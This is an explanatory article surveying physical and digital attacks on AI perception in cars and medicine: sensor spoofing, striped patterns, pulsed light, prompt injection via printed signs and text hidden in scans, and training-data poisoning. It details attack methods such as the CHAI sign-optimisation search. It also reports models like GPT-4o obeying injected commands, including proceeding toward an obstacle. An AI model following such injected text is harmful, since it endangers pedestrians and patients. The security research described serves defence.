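Lane markings, unlike signs, can directly determine where a car steers. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, the security research group of the Chinese internet company Tencent, placed a few small stickers on the road in a test of a Tesla Model S. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, treated the stickers as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver could easily override the system by steering or braking.

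Tencent's test is stronger evidence of danger than a classifier's error, because the car moved in the wrong direction. But it was a demonstration in a prepared setting, and it did not measure how often the stickers would work on other roads or whether ordinary drivers would correct the car in time.

Gupta and Passerone also describe an attack by Sato and colleagues on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people can install in ordinary cars. The attack targeted its automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A patch resembling dirt on the road shifted the software's estimate of the lane to the left, so the car steered left.

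AdvRoad, another method in the survey, is an appearing attack that generates posters to place on the road. The posters resemble the road surface but make camera-based detectors report an obstacle. The tests included both digital and printed posters, but the targets were research detectors. A car could brake for the false obstacle while the person inside sees little more than a patch of road.

### False echoes in lidar

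A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each takes to return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling to the object and back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means that the object is 30 metres away. In lidar spoofing, the attacker sends laser light into the sensor so that it records echoes from places where there is nothing. Enough false points in the right arrangement can look like a vehicle. The attacker can also hide a real object by using interference to remove its points.

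Much of the early work used a single lidar model, the VLP-16. Newer units may vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes convincing false echoes harder to produce. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato et al., 2024) measured attacks on nine lidars from older and newer generations. It found that assumptions based on the VLP-16 did not always hold, but it also presented a removal attack that worked on newer lidars. The tests used sensors and research detectors, not complete production cars.

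Cameras offer another defence. If the lidar detects a vehicle on an empty road, the camera image should show that nothing is there. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed that earlier spoofing attacks failed against systems that combined the two sensors. They then designed the frustum attack, which exploits a gap in what a camera can verify.

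A camera shows the direction of an object much more precisely than its distance. The box around a car in an image therefore corresponds to a long, widening region of space in front of the camera, called a frustum, and a car anywhere in that region could appear inside the same box. The attacker places false lidar points in the frustum of a real car but at a different distance. The camera image still shows a car in the expected direction, so the data from the two sensors appear consistent.

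Hallyburton and colleagues tested three lidar-only models and five that combined lidar with a camera, and all eight were vulnerable. They also showed that the attack worked on the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. Adding a second sensor therefore does not guarantee protection, but it makes the attack harder because a suitable real object must be in view.

Some attacks on lidar use physical objects instead of lasers. According to Gupta and Passerone, Yang and colleagues placed 3D-printed shapes in a scene, and lidar detectors misidentified them as vehicles. Other researchers have designed objects to fool a camera and a lidar at once.

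*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars. It found that real-world testing was lacking and that defences tend not to check whether readings from different sensors match. Its own demonstration combined infrared light with lidar spoofing in simulation.

### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Stereo cameras estimate distance without a laser. Software finds the same point in the images from two cameras and measures how far its position differs between them. For two parallel cameras,

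depth = f · B / s

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the shift of the point between the images, also in pixels. Closer objects shift more.

Repeated patterns make it hard to find the matching point because the stripes look alike. Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance B between the cameras is 0.2 metres. An obstacle 20 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches one to its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 15 pixels and place the obstacle at 13.3 metres, or measure 5 pixels and place it at 40 metres.

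Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities used this known ambiguity in an attack. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind estimated that part of the front vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models had the same weakness.

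The team tested the attack in simulations and on a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university does not identify the vehicle as a production model or report a success rate, so its announcement shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error. Fixing the error would therefore be worthwhile even if nobody ever carried out the attack.

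### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) processing to capture bright and dark areas together. They take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into one image. This works if the lighting stays about the same across the exposures.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) showed that pulsed light can exploit this assumption. The pulses reach some exposures more than others, so the camera merges images that don't match. The merged image may be too bright, but it can also be almost black, which steady light of the same strength would not normally cause.

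The team tested seven standalone cameras, including phone and home security cameras. Compared with steady light, the pulses reduced brightness by at least 80% in half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and in 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as if the scene were dark, in all ten trials with the pulses but in none with steady or irregularly flashing light.

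Strong pulses can also disturb a camera without HDR, so merging does not fully explain the effect. Compared with steady light, 27% of such a camera's frames lost at least half their brightness, but only 1% lost 80% or more. The near-total blackouts mostly affected cameras with HDR or similar processing.

The driving test used a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs OpenPilot and adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. The device was in a parked car with the light three metres ahead. Without the pulses, the screen showed a green path when the way was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but with the pulses it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of the frames, but the areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter.

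Domeke and colleagues could not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, so they do not claim that it failed to detect the objects. In this test, they also compared the pulses only with no light, not with a steady lamp, so ordinary glare rather than the HDR weakness could have caused the missing path.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. In simulation, the effect was strongest in the dark and fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.7 seconds. In daylight, the simulated change in brightness stayed below about 8%. A stationary car at night would be a more plausible target than one passing at speed, although a stronger light might extend the range.

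### Tape and stickers on the sensor

An attacker can avoid the problem of changing views by attaching something to the sensor, because the alteration then moves with the car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) used this method against image classifiers, with a sticker of patterned dots on the camera instead of changes to each object to be misread.

A group from Munich extended the approach to lidar in 2026. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, the cybersecurity writer Laskov (2026) explains that the group's Perspective-Shift Attack involves putting a particular kind of tape over a camera or lidar. He notes that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. He gives no success rate and does not say whether the group tested a complete car or only its sensors.

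The attacker has to touch each car, so targeting many vehicles is harder than with a sign beside the road. But a parked car may be left unattended for hours, and the tape could keep affecting its sensors after the attacker leaves.

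## Attacks through text in the scene and through training data

A patch or a laser makes a model misjudge what is in front of it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can also make mistakes by treating words in the scene as instructions.

In a vision-language model, one part converts the image into lists of numbers, another does the same for the text, and a language model processes both together and writes the answer. The developer supplies a prompt, text that describes the model's task, such as choosing whether a car should brake, turn or continue. The model should treat the camera image only as evidence. But if the image contains writing, the language model processes it together with the developer's instructions and may follow it as a command, which is called prompt injection. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports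 that OpenAI has acknowledged that language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

An attacker who uses text doesn't need the model's gradients, because they can write a phrase, look at the model's answer and try another. Many pixel perturbations stop working when distance and lighting change, but text keeps its meaning as long as the model can still read the letters.

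### Choosing the words and colours of a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing signs that give commands to cars and drones. Other researchers had already misled vision-language models with text in photographs, but UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works, calls *CHAI* the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that control machines.

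The attacker in this threat model can put a sign in front of the camera but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. They can send test images to the target model and see its answers, so the attack is black-box. They also know the developer's prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that prompts often leak or appear in product documentation, but an attacker without the prompt would have to guess which words the system responds to.

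The attacker looks for one sign that works in many photographs, and chooses the design s that maximises

Σ 1[ f(p, g(I_i, s)) = y_i ]

The symbols mean the following:

- I_i is one of the attacker's photographs, and g(I_i, s) is the same photograph with the sign pasted into it.
- p is the developer's prompt, and f is the model's answer.
- y_i is the answer the attacker wants for that photograph.
- 1[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the photographs in which the sign works.

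The search has two stages because trying every phrase in every colour would take far too many queries. In the first, a separate language model generates short commands. The attacker pastes each command, in plain, high-contrast colours, into several photographs and records how often the target follows it. The language model then receives the scores and generates another phrase. Burbano and colleagues stopped at ten phrases to limit queries.

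In the second stage, the attacker chooses the phrase, letter colour and background colour together, using the cross-entropy method. The attacker draws many random designs, keeps the most successful and draws the next batch mostly from designs like them. For example, the attacker might divide the possible letter colours into four ranges and at first draw equally from each. If six of the ten best signs use colours from one range, and all ten count equally, about 60% of the next batch will come from that range.

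Both stages contributed. In tests where the attacker wanted a car to go ahead, the full method worked 84% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 58% for a random phrase from the list in optimised colours and 66% for the listed phrases in plain colours. In one example, GPT-4o did not follow a sign to go ahead past pedestrians until the same word appeared in different colours.

### Street photographs and a miniature car

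For the driving test, Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model to answer a series of questions about six camera views and then choose what the car should do. They ran it with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose parameters are public. Neither had special training for driving. They took the photographs from nuScenes, a public collection shot from a car in city traffic, and picked scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision.

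On the photographs used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. The table gives the results on new photographs and in a separate test with a miniature car. Each figure is the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's action.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
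| New street photographs | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Miniature car, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked as well on new photographs as on the original ones, so an attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see. The InternVL figure for street photographs overstates the signs' effect, because the model chose the attacker's action in a third of cases with no sign present. The sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to control because it recognises text better. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read text could make it more vulnerable, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence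 for that.

The street test added signs digitally to still photographs and measured whether the model named the wrong action. It did not test whether a moving car would read the sign in time.

The miniature car was a robot with a camera, and a second robot blocked its way, so the right command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene with the car's camera in different lighting and positions. The attack could work without hiding the obstacle from the model. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

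A drone simulation came closer to testing a complete system. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of flights when a sign there declared that roof safe.

Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on still images of a similar landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. The sign succeeded 73% of the time with GPT-4o and 66% with InternVL. But the patch tests used a third model, LLaVA, so some of the difference may come from the model.

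Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples. Such signs could make an attack less obvious to bystanders who read only English. None of these tests involved a commercial car.

### Language models in cars on the road

Written instructions on a sign can control a car only if its driving decisions depend on a model that interprets the words. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) cites an unnamed source at a self-driving company who, when asked about CHAI in February 2026, said that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. This does not rule out cars in which such a model contributes to decisions alongside other software.

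Several companies are bringing the technology closer to the road. They often call it a vision-language-action model, because its output includes a driving action as well as text:

- Nvidia's Alpamayo reasons in text about what the car should do. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported in January that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first car to use it, for driver assistance on American roads in 2026. The same article describes Alpamayo as more like a teacher model that carmakers adapt, so it is unclear how much of it runs in the car.
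- A larger version followed in June, with 32 billion parameters. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, developers can distil it into smaller models for use in vehicles, which means training a small model to reproduce the behaviour of the large one.
- DeepRoute.ai, a supplier of driving systems, announced a model with 40 billion parameters in March. Its press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), also mentions more than 250,000 production cars with the company's driving systems, but does not claim that those cars run the new model.

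General-purpose language models have driven a full-size car only as an experiment. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers connected several models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it around cones in a parking lot, where it moved in short lurches.

None of these announcements identifies a production car in which a vision-language model controls the steering or brakes and nothing can overrule it. The Mercedes is the clearest example of a named car with a planned link to a vision-language model, and its driver remains responsible.

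Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that CHAI would be a concern only for a car that relied on one such model for everything. Mobileye's systems combine several models with fixed safety rules. In the company's example, the system decides whether to brake by in effect following the majority of the camera, radar and lidar, so a sign that misled the camera's software would not stop the other two from detecting an obstacle. Mobileye also compares what a car detects with map data from other vehicles, and gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have not followed.

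This is a company's account of its own product and includes no test against CHAI, but the reasoning is plausible when the danger is a solid object. Radar and lidar would help less against a sign that sends a car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, because there is no obstacle to detect. A map could expose the error, unless the car has reason to think that roadworks have changed the route. The car also cannot ignore every unfamiliar sign, because it has to follow temporary signs and road workers' directions.

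### Injected text in cancer images

Hospitals can encounter the same weakness when they give scans to general-purpose models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers, and asked them to describe each image and list any disease. The set had three images of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy images of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue.

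The injected text was a single plain instruction to name the organ but report it as healthy. Clusmann and colleagues put it in the written prompt, the image itself, or another image sent just before. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Without injected text | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
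| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even with no attacker involved (first column), the best model missed about one in six obvious cancers, so none of the four was fit to diagnose patients alone. The instruction still raised every model's miss rate substantially. It worked on all the kinds of image, though less well on ultrasound and endoscopy than on CT and tissue images. Text in the preceding image did less harm than text in the prompt or in the image under examination.

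Some of the text was very hard to see. One version used dark grey letters only 17 of 255 brightness steps lighter than the black background, and another used tiny letters. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, these versions did about as much harm as large, clear text. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% to 14%, below its rate without any attack, which suggests how much results can vary with only 18 patients. Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint text as not obvious to human observers, but they report no test with doctors.

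The study also tested three defenses: adding a reminder to behave ethically to the prompt, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and combining the two. None of these helped three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

An attacker still needs access to the image or the prompt before the model receives it. A hospital may receive scans from an outside radiology practice on a disc or through a server, and anyone who handles them on the way could add the text. Clusmann and colleagues also suggest that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor types into a web-based model. Neither attack would require the model's parameters or a new calculation for each patient, as white-box PGD does.

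### Text and pixel attacks on the same models

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, compared prompt injection with pixel perturbations on newer models, including MedGemma, which has specialised medical training. They used 18 confirmed cancer cases, three from each of six kinds of image. They also tested transfer attacks, building perturbations on three publicly available image-and-text models and trying them on the target models.

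| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

For attackers without access to a model's parameters, injected text worked at least as well as pixel attacks on every model, and far better on the two Claude models. But with full access to MedGemma's parameters, pixel attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could therefore misjudge a model's safety. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet looks very safe against transferred pixel perturbations, but injected text succeeded against it in nearly half of the attempts.

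Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to prompt injection. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only one medical model, which differs from the others in much more than its training data. MedGemma's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet is 10 percentage points, or about two of the 18 cases. Their abstract gives no miss rates without an attack, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those of Clusmann and colleagues.

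Both experiments used general-purpose or openly available models. No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, so the immediate risk is to clinicians and patients who use such models, which the FDA has not authorised.

### False medical articles in training data

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. Developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If many documents repeat a false medical claim, the model may learn to repeat it. An attacker can publish such documents and wait for developers to collect them, without access to the model or a hospital.

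Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this attack on a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their research. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, the dataset was the Pile and AI wrote the false articles. They looked like medical information but contained harmful errors. The researchers also showed how an attacker could hide an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but an automated collector could still pick it up.

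Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this was one million of 100 billion tokens and took 2,000 false articles. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, which is modest and does not mean that 4.8% of the model's answers were harmful. But a widely used model would repeat the errors to many people, whereas text injected into a scan affects only the patients whose scans the attacker can reach.

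Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. These are sets of questions, often from medical exams, that developers use to compare models. They probably missed the poisoning because they cover medicine broadly, so a model that gives dangerous advice on a few targeted subjects can still answer most questions correctly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found a similar problem with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned examples scored close to clean versions on three common medical benchmarks.

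Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure does not measure how often the check would flag correct advice.

The main uncertainty is how well the simulation represents a commercial model. The researchers put the false articles straight into the dataset, so the result does not show how many would remain after a developer tried to remove unreliable or duplicate pages. Carew, who reviewed the research for doctors, also criticises its use of a single training dataset. The attacker also has little control over the outcome, because they cannot choose which patient will ask about the subject or know whether a developer will train on the articles.

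## When a model's error becomes a crash or a misdiagnosis

Most of the experiments described so far measured model-level success, where an attack makes a model give a wrong output. System-level success means that the whole car or clinical process does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop sign or operating on a healthy patient. Other software, other sensors or people may correct a model's error before the system acts on it.

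### Published sign attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the researchers had five functions to attack. They identify the cars only by number, as agreed with the manufacturers when reporting the results to them.

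The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks. They rebuilt three sticker attacks from earlier papers, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each one against two public detectors. This gave six altered signs for each function, or 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and as it passes a speed limit sign.

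Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run, while the other two hid a stop sign from Car 2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%.

The two successes would have been hard to predict. One used RP2, which had the lowest originally reported transfer rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its designers' own tests, but it failed on all four cars. Car 2 resisted the other four stop-sign attacks and all six speed-limit attacks. An attacker therefore can't tell from published results which sign will work on which car, but could rent a car of the target model and try several signs.

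Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that works 70% of the time would succeed in all three runs about a third of the time. The test also measured only what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car that obeys signs by itself would have failed to stop.

### How a car's memory of signs changes the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove past where the sign had been, Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted to it every time. These cars seem to store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it. An ordinary object tracker drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

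With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose that the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and that an attack works 80% of the time at each:

hiding = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

appearing = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

The hiding attack succeeds on about one approach in three, while the appearing attack almost never fails.

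An average success rate can therefore be misleading. In an example from the paper, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern fails every time, because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it, while an appearing attack with the same pattern always succeeds.

To correct the published figures, the researchers divided the approach into n equal bands of distance and measured f(i), the share of video frames in band i in which the attack worked. They then calculated

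hiding = f(1)^k · f(2)^k · … · f(n)^k

appearing = 1 − (1 − f(1))^k · (1 − f(2))^k · … · (1 − f(n))^k

k = d / (n · v · t)

Here d is the distance over which the car would normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to detect and memorise a sign. The exponent k is the number of periods of length t in each band.

The table gives the results for white-box hiding attacks on research detectors, averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second.

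| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 fell so far because it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, and a low rate in one distance band lowers the whole product. SIB worked in more than half of the frames in every band, so it would still be a serious threat to a car with sign memory. For transfer attacks, the average across the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

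These estimates depend heavily on t, which only the manufacturers know. For RP2 at 25 mph, the formula gives 10.5% if t is one second and 1.1% if it is half a second. The tests on the cars showed only that one second was enough.

The formulas also assume the chances are independent, but successive views of a sign look much alike. If the five chances in the earlier example always succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would work 80% of the time. The true gap in success rates between hiding and appearing attacks is therefore probably smaller than the formulas give.

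Sign memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed either. Car 1 resisted every attack though it showed no sign memory, and Car 2, the only car fooled, had it. The attacks may have transferred badly. The low speed also favoured the cars with a memory. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect the sign than they would on a road.

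Appearing attacks worked well on commercial cars in a separate study. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that altered signs made two production cars display a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs so one success could not carry over into the next. The cars and the attack differed from those in the hiding tests, so the gap between 97% and 6.7% can't be attributed to memory alone. As in the hiding tests, the result covers what the cars displayed, not whether they braked.

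### Whether the car stops in time

A car that obeys stop signs by itself must detect them early enough to brake. It needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 15 metres. An attack that works only within the last 15 metres comes too late, because the car has already begun to brake.

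*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, had examined this problem in simulation. The team filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. The simulator then dropped detections at those rates while tracking, planning and control software drove the car. The team tested five pairings of a published attack with a detector, with ten runs at each speed from 25 to 35 mph. No pairing made the car pass the stop line at any speed at which it normally stopped, even though the best attack had an average success rate of 71% against its detector.

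That 71% average is misleading because it counts every missed sign as a success for the attack, including signs the detector would have missed anyway. The attack was RP2 and the detector was YOLO v2, an old model that detected no unaltered signs beyond 20 metres. From 10 metres outwards, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign at least as often as the unaltered one. The 2024 study gives the same success rates for RP2 at each distance, so its starting figure of 56.8% has the same flaw.

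The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers had prepared their patterns for all image sizes equally, but an approaching car's camera records a sign at small sizes more often than at large ones. A sign that is 10 pixels tall at 40 metres is 20 pixels tall at 20 metres and 40 pixels tall at 10 metres. A car driving at a steady speed from 40 to 10 metres away spends two thirds of that time on the first 20 metres, while the sign measures between 10 and 20 pixels. When optimising the new patterns, the researchers therefore sampled each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s². They also concentrated on the distances between where the detector first detects the sign and where the car must brake.

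These two changes raised the rate at which the car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points on average. FTE's success rate against YOLO v5 rose from 0% to 100% at 35 mph, but only to 10% at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. The original 0% also depended on how soon the tracker forgot a missing object and how hard the car braked. Across other settings, the unmodified FTE attack at 35 mph succeeded in 18% of runs on average and in up to 50%. So the early failures are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows how the car brakes.

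Attacks that hide pedestrians were dangerous even without redesign. A published T-shirt pattern caused the simulated car to hit the person wearing it in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version raised that to 82%.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, can correct a camera's error, but how well it does so depends on how the car resolves disagreements among them. Suppose an attack deceives the camera 80% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time, independently.

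| Rule for accepting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 8% | 82% |
| Both sensors detect it | 82% | 8% |

A car that treats an object as real when either of its two sensors detects it will miss fewer pedestrians but brake for more false obstacles. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false braking, but the car will miss more pedestrians.

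Real systems combine sensors in more complicated ways. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* covered three designs. The first uses the results from one sensor to guide the analysis of the other's data, the second merges the data inside a single neural network, and the third combines the sensors' results when it tracks objects over time. The frustum attack worked because its false lidar points agreed with the camera image.

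The sensors' errors are also not independent if one object deceives both. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) studied such physical attacks. In the example above, an attack that deceived both sensors together 80% of the time would succeed at that rate under either rule.

Fusion helps less with road signs, because radar and lidar are poorly suited to reading them. A map could supply the missing information, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that most manufacturers use one this way. Of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, 13 described camera-based sign recognition on their websites or in their manuals, and 12 of those mentioned no other source of data.

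### Emergency braking and the driver

If perception fails, automatic emergency braking or the driver may still prevent a crash. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested both in a simulator, using the OpenPilot software. They considered a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead, which makes that vehicle seem further away, and a patch on the road, which makes the car steer wrongly. They simulated the effects of these patches by changing the software's estimates directly, by amounts taken from earlier research, so the results assume that the attack has already deceived the model.

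Emergency braking relies on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car at 50 mph is 19 metres behind one at 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second, which leaves 2.1 seconds. At this speed the simulated system starts braking at 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. The attack adds 38 metres to the estimated distance, which raises the estimated time to 6.4 seconds, so the system doesn't brake at all.

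With no safeguards, every simulated attack ended in an accident (a collision or leaving the lane). Accidents also occurred in 12 of 120 runs without an attack. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
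| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |

When the attack falsified the distance, emergency braking prevented every accident if it had an independent sensor, but only one in five without it. The sensor helped little against false steering, because emergency braking is not designed to keep a car in its lane. Faster driver reactions helped more there. A driver with a reaction time of one second prevented 78% of the steering accidents, but only 53% of those caused by a false distance.

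Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme commands lowered that to 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. But the driver and the check prevented only 38% without the emergency brake, so the check may be the real cause.

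The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always responded to a warning. Real drivers may have stopped watching the road because the system usually works, or may react to a warning in the wrong way. Some cars also switch off their own emergency braking while driver-assistance software is active. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so an independent sensor is more important.

### Radiologists and altered scans

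Radiologists should be best at catching attacks that don't visibly change the image. If an invisible perturbation makes a model report cancer, the radiologist still sees a healthy breast. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts may easily catch such a mismatch. The heart-tracing experiment by Han and colleagues supports this, because the specialists judged that nearly all the altered tracings showed the same rhythm as the originals.

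An attacker can also change the medical content of the image, so that the radiologist and the model both see false evidence. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that does this to CT scans of the lungs. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network creates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the images are realistic. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre, and the first network fills the gap. A network trained on tumours adds a tumour, while one trained on tiny harmless nodules replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue.

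Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of cases with tumours removed (90% according to the patient counts in the detailed results). On the 20 genuine scans, they made one error in 60 readings. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A cancer-screening model also reported cancer in every scan with an added tumour, so a second opinion from it would have confirmed the false diagnosis.

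The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added tumours still deceived them 60% of the time, and the removals 87% of the time. There were only five scans of each kind, so 60% is 9 of 15 readings. Warnings probably help less with removals because a removed tumour, unlike an added one, leaves nothing obvious to examine closely.

Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an attacker could reach the scans. In a test at a working hospital, they secretly connected a device to a CT scanner and altered images crossing the network. Hospitals often don't encrypt this internal traffic, partly because old equipment doesn't support encryption.

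Zhou and colleagues used GANs to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. Their diagnostic model had classified 363 test images correctly, and its answer changed for 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing signs of cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it for 209 of 319.

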